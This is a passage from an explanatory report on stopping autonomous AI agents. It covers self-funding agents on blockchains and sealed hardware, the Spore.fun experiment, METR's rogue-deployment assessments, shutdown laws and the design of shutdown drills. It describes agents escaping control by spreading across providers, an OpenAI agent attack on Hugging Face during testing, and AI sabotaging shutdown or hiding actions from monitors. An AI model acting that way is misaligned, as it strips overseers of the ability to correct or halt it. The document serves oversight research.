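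The author does not consider such agents a likely threat to humanity's survival and expects mostly scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing. The essay compares them to computer viruses, which waste money and time and erode trust, and cites Emotet's return within a year as a sign of how persistent such a nuisance can be. In a reply, the author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 at below 20 percent, not counting scams that people start.

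One reader thought that most self-copying agents would earn money honestly, because trade is a much larger part of the economy than crime. Another worried that a population of agents under selection could become dangerous even if no single agent in it was especially capable. A third, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found that it rarely acted without asking permission, but expected this to matter less once people could remove the safeguards from equally capable open-weight models.

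### Keys and computing without an owner

An agent on an ordinary server depends on accounts that a company can close. Some developers have tried to remove this dependence by using a blockchain, which is a record of payments and programs. Many independent computers keep identical copies of the record, so no single computer can change it. Whoever has a secret number, called a private key, controls the money recorded under it. No bank checks the key holder's identity, so a program can hold the key.

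On a normal machine, an administrator could read an agent's key and take its money. Some processors prevent this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The environment can also prove which program is running inside it. If an agent generates its key there, the developer never has it. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent that has exclusive control of its account on the social network X and can send and receive ether.

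The blockchain stores the agent's money, but the agent runs on somebody's computer. Networks such as Phala supply sealed hardware from many separate owners, who are paid in tokens. An agent can also buy model access with cryptocurrency. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, report that Venice.ai sells the use of open-weight models this way without requiring an account. Their project is a speculative design about agents that carry out dead people's wishes, but these services exist.

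Developers may give up the power to stop their own agents to prevent interference. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed developers, founders and experts and found that many wanted protection from censorship and from manipulation by whoever runs the agent. An owner who can stop an agent can also threaten to stop it, or change what it does. Hu, Liu and Rong warn that the same protection can make things worse if the agent's decisions are flawed, since language models still make errors and attackers can mislead them.

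The agent also has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues call such an agent self-funding, but the evidence that agents can reach this point is thin. They cite a developer whose agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite MiniMax M2.5, a model that can cost about $1 an hour to run, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with those earnings and that model cost would have about $32 left for its server and other expenses.

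Agents have become much better at paid work since then. In April, Qu and colleagues quoted a success rate of 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent. The index does not measure profit, and an agent that relied on Fable 5.2 could suddenly lose access to it. Even so, lack of skill is now a weaker reason to expect such agents to go bankrupt.

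### Spore.fun

The best-documented attempt to build such a population is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched on 25 December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed it for four months, examined its payments and interviewed two of its developers.

Each agent began by issuing a meme coin, a token whose value depends almost entirely on attention. It promoted the coin on X and used its funds to rent sealed hardware from Phala. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce by copying its settings with random changes, creating a new wallet and launching another coin. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

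The original agent had two children, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still alive, with $114,072 in its wallet. Trading bots had wiped out one generation by buying up new coins the moment they appeared, and the developers had to change the launch procedure twice to protect later ones. People also repeated insults to an agent until it stored them in its memory and began to use them.

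The agents also depended on X, which could suspend their accounts. Without an audience, their coins would have had few buyers. X required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools.

Two papers by the same researchers disagree about whether the developers could stop the agents. The 2025 case study reports that the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent at will. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) states that even the original developers cannot terminate an agent once it is running. The developers might have removed the switch between the two papers, but the later one does not mention this. The case study is the stronger evidence for early 2025 because it drew on interviews with the people who built the system. Spore.fun shows that agents can hold money, pay for computing and reproduce, but the reported kill switch makes it a poor example of agents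 that nobody can stop.

### When the owner dies

On a blockchain, an owner who has died looks the same as one who is inactive. Suppose Ines had moved her agent to a network like Phala and kept the only key that could stop it. If she died or lost the key, the agent would keep running until its money ran out. At a dollar an hour, it would cost $8,760 a year to run. A wallet as large as the surviving Spore.fun agent's would pay for 13 years if it kept its value and the agent earned nothing.

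The agent could also drift from its owner's purpose over that time. Hu and Fangting expect this to happen as suppliers replace its model and new experiences accumulate in its memory. With no owner to correct it, the agent would tend to keep whatever behaviour brings in money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is speculative design, so this is a reasoned guess rather than an observation.

It centres on an imaginary technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 20 February 2035. Under the standard, every agent on the chain must have a human owner and a named heir. When witnesses confirm the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody does, the community votes on who should take charge.

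The two designers then tried to defeat their own rule, using language models to play both sides. They found that thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or hide a real death and keep collecting the agent's earnings. Someone might also murder the owner of a valuable agent. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it and inherits itself through an invented human heir.

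A simpler rule would avoid some of these problems. The agent would stop unless its owner renewed its permission every few months, so nobody would have to prove a death. But Ines might lose a working agent by forgetting to renew its permission, and a thief with her key could keep renewing it forever. The developer would also have to build the rule in before sealing the agent, because nobody could add it afterwards.

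### Who can still intervene

An agent whose owner has died is ownerless only if nobody else can stop it. Each seller it buys services from has some power over it.

| Who | What they can do | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | Switch it off | Copies on other machines |
| Seller of model access | Refuse the agent's calls | The agent, once it finds another seller |
| Issuer of a dollar-backed token | Freeze the tokens in the agent's wallet | Spending in currencies that have no issuer |
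| Cryptocurrency exchange | Refuse to convert the agent's money | Payments to anyone who accepts its tokens |
| Social network | Suspend its account | The agent, probably with less income |
| Validators, who approve a blockchain's transactions | Halt the chain or change its rules | The program itself, and money on other chains |

Machine owners have the most direct power to stop an agent, because they can cut the electricity even to sealed hardware. But the seal hides what a program is doing. According to Hu and Rong, a machine owner on such a network cannot know what they are hosting, so someone else would have to identify the agent for them. If the agent had a copy elsewhere with access to the same money, switching off one machine would do little to stop it.

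The companies that issue dollar-backed tokens, or stablecoins, can freeze the balance at a particular address without finding the machine the agent runs on. Ether has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it this way. A meme coin that the agent issued itself has no outside issuer either, but the agent would have to find suppliers who accept it or swap it for something they do accept. If an exchange refused the swap, the agent could be unable to pay its rent despite a large nominal balance.

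Hu and Fangting compare such measures to quarantine, because the measures isolate an agent without destroying it, and a later payment could revive it.

Whether an agent can be stopped depends more on how many providers it uses than on how advanced its technology is. Qu and colleagues describe an early stage in which an agent earns its own money but runs with only one host. That host can stop the agent, however much money the agent has. They argue that central control by companies and governments would make self-funding agents rarer but could not rule them out, since an agent can spread across several providers and countries. For a harm such as spam, making these agents rare might be enough.

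Developers may also keep some control over their agents' money. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their earnings, so that the developer profits. A developer who can empty a shared wallet can stop every copy that has no other funds, so agents built for profit may be easier to stop than those released as experiments.

### Splitting Ethereum and halting BNB Chain

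If the individual suppliers don't act, the people who run a blockchain might still act together. Two thefts show how much this depends on the chain.

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. In June 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in the program and moved more than $50 million worth of ether into an account, but the fund's rules blocked withdrawals from that account for several weeks. No company could order the money back. Ethereum's developers wrote new software that would move the ether to a program where investors could claim refunds, and everyone who ran the network had to decide whether to install the software. On 20 July, about five weeks after the theft, most of the network switched to the new version. The rest kept the old version, where the theft was never reversed, and it still runs today as Ethereum Classic.

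In October 2022, an attacker created two million coins, worth about $570 million, on BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance. The chain had only 26 active validators, and its organisers contacted them. The validators halted the whole chain within hours, and new software then blocked the attacker's addresses. The attacker had already moved roughly $100 million to other chains, and the halt also prevented all other users from making payments.

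BNB Chain probably acted faster because its organisers had to reach only a few dozen validators, and needed just enough of them to keep the rest from approving new transactions. Ethereum's developers had to persuade a much larger and more divided group to accept a permanent change. Hu and Rong write that validators cannot censor one program without violating the chain's rules, but in both cases people got around that by changing the rules.

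Neither measure would directly stop an AI agent, because its program runs outside the blockchain. Halting the chain would freeze the agent's money along with everyone else's, but the agent could keep working until its next bill was due. An agent with money on two chains might not stop at all. A split would be even less reliable, because the agent would have a wallet on both versions of the chain and might find someone to accept either currency.

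The victims of these thefts also had large sums at stake and could identify a particular address. A chain's validators would have less reason to inconvenience all their users to stop one agent that was sending false invoices.

### METR's two assessments

In November 2024, the AI safety organisation METR judged that if capable rogue agents (those running without permission) spread across many small, hidden clusters of computers, it would be impractical for the authorities to shut most of them down.

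METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) seems more reassuring. METR studied whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

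The two findings are compatible because they concern different agents and different defenders. The 2024 judgement was about whether authorities could find agents among the world's hosting companies and private machines, assuming the agents were capable, had left their developer and could pay for computers. The 2026 report examined whether particular agents could establish themselves in the first place, inside a company that owned the hardware and could search it. A company might reliably remove rogue agents from its own network even if police had little hope of finding the same agents elsewhere.

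METR had unusually good access for the 2026 assessment. The four companies let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see confidential information about monitoring. But each company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, and could remove confidential details from the published report. METR stands by its conclusions, though it acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

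METR's findings apply only to the period from 16 February to 16 March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July was more than a small lapse, but the agents did not withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

The attack offers little evidence about the 2024 judgement, because those agents never tried to establish themselves elsewhere. Spore.fun is a closer test in one respect, since its agents paid for their own computing outside any AI company. But they advertised themselves on X, their payments were public and their developers had a kill switch, so nobody had to search for a hidden cluster.

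## Who may order AI agents to stop

Most agents still have an owner, a hosting company and a model provider. A government that wants to stop a population of agents has to give its order to one of these three. Whether it may do so depends on who can give the order, who must obey it, what evidence justifies it, and who checks that the agents have stopped. The EU AI Act, a Korean law from 2020 and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, differ greatly on these points.

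| | EU AI Act | Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since 2024, taking effect in stages | In force | Bill in a House committee |
| Who decides | The organisation using the system, a national authority or the European Commission | The head of any central government agency | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Who must act | Mainly makers and users of high-risk systems, and makers of general-purpose models | Anyone who develops, uses or provides the technology | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a very costly AI system |
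| On what evidence | Reason to think the system presents a risk | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | A serious incident that has already happened |
| Who checks | Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped | Nobody is named | The Secretary, by audit or inspection |

### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The maker must build the button, and the organisation using the system must assign someone to oversee it. Perez points out that no public authority may press the button, and that the Act does not define a safe state.

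The organisation must also suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. The organisation that would lose money by stopping therefore also judges whether to stop. An agent that schedules nurses might count as high-risk, but one that sells second-hand books almost certainly would not, so Ines would have no such duty.

If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk, it can require the responsible company to fix, withdraw or recall the system, and a recall can include disabling systems already in use. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or about three weeks. An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat would take about 1,000 turns in that time.

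The European Commission has a separate power to require providers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order could cut off many agents at once, along with everyone else who uses the model.

According to Perez, some of the national authorities' powers over high-risk systems take effect on 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so some of them may not apply yet.

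### Korea's emergency shutdown

Of the three laws, only Korea's would let an official ask someone like Ines directly to shut down her agent, whatever she used it for. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, user or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

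However, Ines's agent might not have an emergency shutdown function, because the science minister can only recommend that developers and providers adopt one. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to build such a function. That law also lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. Perez doubts that the older power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no single body is responsible for using it.

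### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

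The sponsor's draft of 13 July would require the companies it covers to be able to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition would cover hijacked agents that send false invoices, even if the damage were far less than $100 million.

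The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary would have to verify this. That is stricter than some earlier orders. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from its customers' pictures, and relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Even with the Secretary's verification, an audit of a model company would miss agents that had switched to another provider.

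The attack on Hugging Face might not have counted as a covered incident under the bill, which excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model.

The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. Lieu argued in August that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill fits those models well because the companies that own them also run them, but it would do little about a model that people have downloaded.

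### How rarely the law requires a stop

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two laws each from China and Korea, and one each from Vietnam and California. The California law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer modifies the AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else. California and New York also require developers to report serious incidents, including a model deceiving its developer, but neither state lets the office that receives the report stop the model.

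Only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system that is already running. Vietnam's agencies can require a suspension when necessary after a serious incident, without waiting for the operator to act. No law in the survey covers the servers, chips or electricity supply that agents rely on. The survey is not exhaustive, and it leaves out laws on particular activities, such as driving, that also apply to AI.

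### What stopped harmful systems in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often harmful AI gets stopped, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

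Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80 percent. In the other 241, the most common stop was a company's own decision (76), followed by government orders (58), court orders (41) and cut-offs by a platform or cloud provider (34). Automatic technical cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the least common (32).

The 80 percent does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail, because a quick stop that prevented any harm is less likely to reach the database. The study also did not count stops that came after the harm was over. For example, it records no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

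The two models agreed in 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in 60 percent on what could have stopped it. Perez settled the disagreements personally or by rules fixed in advance. In unclear cases, those rules favoured finding that a stop had happened. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the result in five, so agreement between the models does not guarantee a correct answer.

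Of the unstopped incidents, 632 could have been stopped, but only with new legal authority or new technology. Perez attributes 506 of these to missing authority and 126 to missing technology. However, one coding rule automatically treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. The overall figure therefore reflects deepfakes more than agents.

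For agentic systems, the result was the opposite, with 30 technical gaps and five legal ones. But Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agentic, and only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Six incidents are too few to show what usually keeps people from stopping an agent like Ines's.

Perez's figures also imply that nobody stopped the system in 82 of the 120 agentic incidents, and that somebody could have in 47 of those, while something needed to stop it was missing in the other 35. The rules for unclear cases may have inflated the 47. OpenAI's decision in June to let its test continue was a failure to stop a system that could have been stopped, and a new power to order a stop or a better switch would not necessarily have prevented it.

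### Duties at each place an agent can be halted

Perez proposes that whoever controls a point where an agent can be halted should have to maintain a way to halt it there and use it when ordered. The last column applies this proposal to Ines.

| Place | Who would have the duty | What the duty could mean for Ines's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the servers that run it | Model provider | Refuse the agent's requests |
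| Connections to tools and services | Operator | Cut its access to her mailbox, shop and card |
| The server that runs the agent software | Operator or hosting company | Suspend the server |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | Disable the processors that run its model |
| Electricity | Power company or data centre | Cut the power to the machines |

A government agency would also get emergency power over computing companies, model hosts and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. It could order them to interrupt a particular activity when serious harm was imminent, whereas the US bill requires an incident first. Each order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other customers, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short time unless the agency showed it was still needed.

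All the companies needed to stop an agent would have to agree on a shutdown plan before anyone deployed it. This could work for a bank that runs one large system with a few known suppliers. It would work poorly for self-hosted agents, because 10,000 operators would need 10,000 plans and could change suppliers the next day. Permanent duties on hosting companies and model providers would be more practical.

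Perez expects some stops to fail and so wants the law to limit the irreversible actions an agent can take. A storage company could keep deleted files recoverable, and a bank could hold certain payments for a time. If Ines's bank held her agent's larger payments for a day, she would have time to cancel a fraudulent one even if the stop came late.

### Data centres and personal computers

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a much larger danger: advanced AI systems that have escaped human control or that attackers are using for major cyberattacks. They list several emergency measures. Authorities could trace a system to its hardware, for instance through its internet address. Cloud companies, financial services and online job sites could check their customers' identities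 to make it harder for the system to spread. Stock markets and power grids could have circuit breakers to keep one failure from causing others.

The researchers consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down a system that runs only in data centres, because authorities can register and inspect these large sites and control the chips there. A system that has spread to personal computers may be impossible to shut down. For that case, they suggest studying last resorts such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or using cyberweapons on a massive scale. Any of these would do far more damage than agents sending false invoices.

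Many self-hosted agents fall on both sides of this divide. If Ines's agent ran on a laptop at home but called a model in a data centre, an order to the model provider could still cut off its access to the model. Such an order can achieve less as the models that run on a laptop become more capable.

### The case against a broad stopping power

Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would use the power to shut down AI, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The June order to Anthropic supports this concern, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. The US bill also defines loss of control so broadly that an official could use a minor fault as a pretext for shutting down a company the government disliked.

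The bill has some safeguards. The Secretary's action would have to be proportionate, and Congress would receive a report. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but that might take weeks or months. Perez's expiry date would be a stronger protection, because the government would have to justify the order again to keep it in force. But agents still installed and trying to reach their model could start working again as soon as the order lapsed.

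A broad order could also harm people who depend on the agents. The bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to consider the same risk before a full shutdown. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. That requirement would work well for a hospital ward, though the hospital would have to keep paying people who can draw up a nursing schedule by hand. It would not help small businesses like Ines's.

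Attackers might also gain control of the stop command. Perez proposes authenticating every stop command and checking the sender's authority with a mechanism the agent cannot alter. If many companies each controlled part of the shutdown, a thief with one stolen key could not stop every agent, but Perez acknowledges that an impostor would have more companies to target. Someone could send a hosting company a forged emergency order and shut down a competitor's business for an afternoon.

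Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority. But they argue that governments which wait until dangerous AI is widespread will need much more intrusive measures, and that even those may fail. This argument is good when applied to models that still run in only a few data centres, but weaker for agents already on thousands of private machines, where it is too late to act early.

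### One order and 10,000 operators

Suppose 10,000 people each run one agent, 4,000 of them in the United States, 3,000 in the EU, 1,000 in Korea and 2,000 elsewhere. A malicious add-on makes all the agents send false invoices, and the US government wants to stop the agents.

The US government has no AI law that lets it order the 4,000 American operators to stop. It could use the courts to seize the criminals' server, as in the botnet cases, or stretch another law, as it did with export controls in June. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could order the largest model companies to block the agents' pattern of use. The companies could block it for customers in every country, including many of the 6,000 operators abroad. But this would not affect operators who used downloaded models or smaller providers, and the Secretary still could not give orders to a hosting company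 that only rented out the servers.

In the EU, the law would not require a bookseller's agent to have a stop button or its owner to suspend it. A national authority might try to use its general power over risky systems, but only in its own country. The Commission could force a whole model off the market, but that would be a poor remedy for a malicious add-on. Korean officials could not use the emergency shutdown, because false invoices do not threaten anyone's life.

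Among the remaining countries, Vietnam could require a suspension if it considered the fraud a serious incident. Australia, Canada, India and the United Kingdom had no binding AI statute in July 2026, according to Perez, so their governments would have to rely on other laws.

Now suppose the agents work for pharmacies and start telling patients to take dangerous doses. In Korea, officials could demand an emergency shutdown from all 1,000 operators. Some European pharmacies might have to suspend their agents, and ten deaths would clearly meet the US bill's threshold. Governments would have much more power, but they would still have to find the operators and get them to read the order.

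A court could try to avoid this problem by ordering one model company to cut off the agents worldwide. Courts have disagreed about such orders. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove search results worldwide, but in 2019 the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. A model company might therefore have to obey an order in one country that a court in another would not have made.

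The governments would also struggle to find out how many agents had stopped. Under the US bill, the Secretary would check the model companies but not the agents. The Korean law does not provide for any check, and the EU Act does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. No official would be responsible for adding up the results across countries, so nobody could say whether 100 or 5,000 agents were still running.

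## What tests would show that a population can be stopped

Claims that AI can be shut down are rarely specific enough to test. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". No result could disprove this claim, because it doesn't specify which systems would stop or by when. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists questions that officials may have to answer before ordering a shutdown, including who controls the switch and how anyone will verify that it worked.

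### A claim that could turn out to be false

A testable claim might read: "Of all the OpenClaw agents running at noon on 1 March, at least 95 percent will stop within 24 hours of an order and stay off for 30 days." It specifies the population, the share that must stop, the deadline and how long the agents must stay off. If a tenth of the agents are still running on 3 March, the claim is false.

The claim also needs a definition of "stop". An agent may still be sending email after its control panel has disappeared from the internet, so it should count as stopped only if it takes no actions through any of its accounts. If a copy is running on another server, the agent should count as still running.

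A test's deadline for stopping the agents should depend on the harm they could cause. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies agents inside a single AI company and treats control as lost if people can't halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. By that standard, stopping agents within 24 hours may be soon enough when the harm is spam but not when it is stolen patient records.

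Some agents escape a shutdown at each step, so the share stopped is the product of the success rates at every step. Suppose an order reaches 80 percent of 10,000 agents, 95 percent of those stop, and 90 percent of the ones that stopped are still off a month later. The share still off is then 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 68 percent. Of the 3,160 agents running at that point, 2,000 never received the order, 400 received it and carried on, and 760 stopped and came back. An official could accurately report 95 percent compliance among agents that received the order while almost a third of all agents were running.

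If the three rates were equal, each would have to be 98.3 percent to stop 95 percent of agents overall. Perfect compliance would raise the overall rate from 68 percent to only 72 percent, while perfect coverage would raise it to about 86 percent. The 86 percent figure holds only if the newly reached agents behave like the others, which is doubtful if their owners were hard to reach because they had stopped paying attention.

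### Estimating the population

The share of agents stopped means little without knowing how many there are, and scans of OpenClaw agents in 2026 produced totals that differed several-fold. Ecologists can estimate the size of an animal population they can't count directly. They catch some fish from a lake, mark them, put them back, and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

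Two independent internet scans can be used to estimate how many agents exist. Suppose the first finds 6,000 agents, the second finds 5,000, and 3,000 appear in both. The first scan found 60 percent of the agents in the second. If it also found 60 percent of all agents, the total is 10,000. In general, if the scans find *a* and *b* agents with *m* in common, the estimated population is *ab*/*m*.

The scans found 8,000 different agents between them, so the method implies that both missed another 2,000. The 95 percent margin of error from chance alone is about 160 agents either way, which is misleadingly precise because the method assumes that every agent could have turned up in either scan.

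Suppose another 5,000 agents have control panels that are closed to the internet. Neither scan can find them, so all three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 10,000, although the true total is 15,000. A shutdown that stopped 6,840 agents would have stopped 46 percent of the true total, rather than the 68 percent calculated from the estimate.

The estimate can be too low even if every agent has some chance of appearing. Suppose 4,000 carelessly set-up agents each have a 90 percent chance of appearing in each of two scans, and 6,000 better-protected ones have a 20 percent chance. Each scan finds about 4,800 agents, and about 3,480 appear in both. The formula gives about 6,600 agents instead of 10,000, because most of the agents found in both scans are the carelessly set-up ones, which are easier to find.

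Address changes cause the opposite error. If half of the 3,000 shared agents moved to new internet addresses between the scans, they would look like different agents. The overlap would fall to 1,500 and the estimate would double to 20,000.

It would be better to compare a scan with a different kind of list, such as a model provider's record of accounts that OpenClaw agents use, because an agent with a closed panel still has to call a model. With three or more lists, statisticians can partly correct for agents that tend to appear on the same lists. An agent that has a closed panel and runs its model on the same machine might not appear on any list, so the organisers of a test should call their total a minimum or limit the claim to agents that call a commercial model.

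### How many agents to test

Organisers who can't test every agent could test a random sample. If each agent has a chance *p* of failing to stop, the chance that all *n* agents in the sample stop is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if all *n* do stop, the organisers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

With 300 trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 percent. To show that at most 0.1 percent of agents would fail, the organisers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent, and they would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1 percent.

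A failure rate of 0.1 percent leaves 10 out of 10,000 agents running. If any one of them could publish the patient records, the organisers would want to know that every agent would stop. To be 95 percent confident of that, they would have to test 9,500 of the 10,000, because testing fewer would leave more than a 5 percent chance of missing a single agent that wouldn't stop.

These figures assume that agents fail independently. On Moltbook, where people had an average of 88 agents each, 3,000 agents might belong to only 34 people. If each person's agents all stop or all keep running, the test amounts to 34 trials, and even if every agent stopped, it could not rule out a failure rate of about 8 percent among operators.

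A shared channel is even harder to test. A drill that sends 10,000 messages through one mailing list tests 10,000 operators but the list only once. To show that the list fails completely at most one time in 200, the organisers would have to run about 600 drills without such a failure. They would do better to add a second, unrelated channel.

A rough estimate takes much less work. If about 68 percent of agents would stop, an estimate from a random sample of 1,000 would usually be within three percentage points of the true figure.

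### Who ends up in the sample

A drill limited to volunteers would make a shutdown look easier than it is. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 operators volunteer, and their agents stop 95 percent of the time. If the other agents stop only half the time, the true rate is 59 percent, but the drill would measure 95 percent. Recruiting more volunteers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

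Testing only registered agents introduces a similar bias, since people who register their agents are more likely to follow other rules. The organisers also already have these agents' addresses, so such a drill can't measure how many agents a shutdown order would miss.

If the organisers announce the date of a drill, operators can check their settings, renew expired keys and arrange to be at their desks, and hosting companies can put extra staff on duty. The drill would then show how well a shutdown works when people have prepared for it. Some operators might also switch their agents off beforehand to avoid the disruption, so the drill would not test those agents.

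Testing agents from only one supplier is risky, because response rates in South Australia's solar tests varied widely between companies. The sample should cover many hosting companies, countries and model providers, and some drills should take place at night or on public holidays.

Some operators will refuse to take part even if the sample is well drawn, and the organisers should report those refusals. Suppose they select 3,000 agents, the operators of 600 refuse, and 2,300 of the remaining 2,400 stop. The rate among participants is 96 percent, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 77 percent, if none of the 600 would have stopped, to 97 percent, if all of them would have. Criminals would not take part, so a drill that requires consent can't show how their agents would respond.

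### What exercises have measured so far

No exercise published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many agents stopped across many independent operators. Companies or governments may have run one privately. The public record consists mainly of discussions and of demonstrations in which one person or company tested its own controls.

Governments and AI companies have held discussion exercises since at least June 2024, when US officials met companies at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that officials did not disclose what incident the participants simulated. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop in Washington where participants worked through ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control over AI.

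*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model whose developer had government backing. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the officials lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer.

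These exercises revealed a delay that a technical test would miss, though they could not show how many agents would stop. Officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand what counted as one. A 24-hour deadline that starts when the order goes out does not include that time. Organisers should therefore also record the time from the first warning, which in OpenAI's case in July was much longer than the time it took to act.

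OpenAI's teams also "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", a spokesperson told Curi (2026) for *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Anthropic declined to comment.

Single-operator demonstrations have tested working switches. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a hard stop, a spending limit, a pause that waits for human approval, and a control that breaks repetitive loops. Ines could use all four. But Hemingway controlled the software being tested, so the experiments don't show whether agents can be stopped when their operators never install such controls.

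Official guidance, too, has so far concentrated on individual organisations. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers and testers of powerful agents to run drills, build ways to terminate agents quickly, and test their controls before relying on them. Every company could follow this advice fully without anyone learning whether they could all stop their agents at the same time.

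In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu argues that a completed cybersecurity assessment can't establish whether an organisation's current defences and response procedures will work together. Hsu proposes that government agencies and the companies that run critical infrastructure share criteria for their exercises. Shared criteria for agent shutdown tests would at least stop one company from counting delivered shutdown messages as a success while another counted stopped programs.

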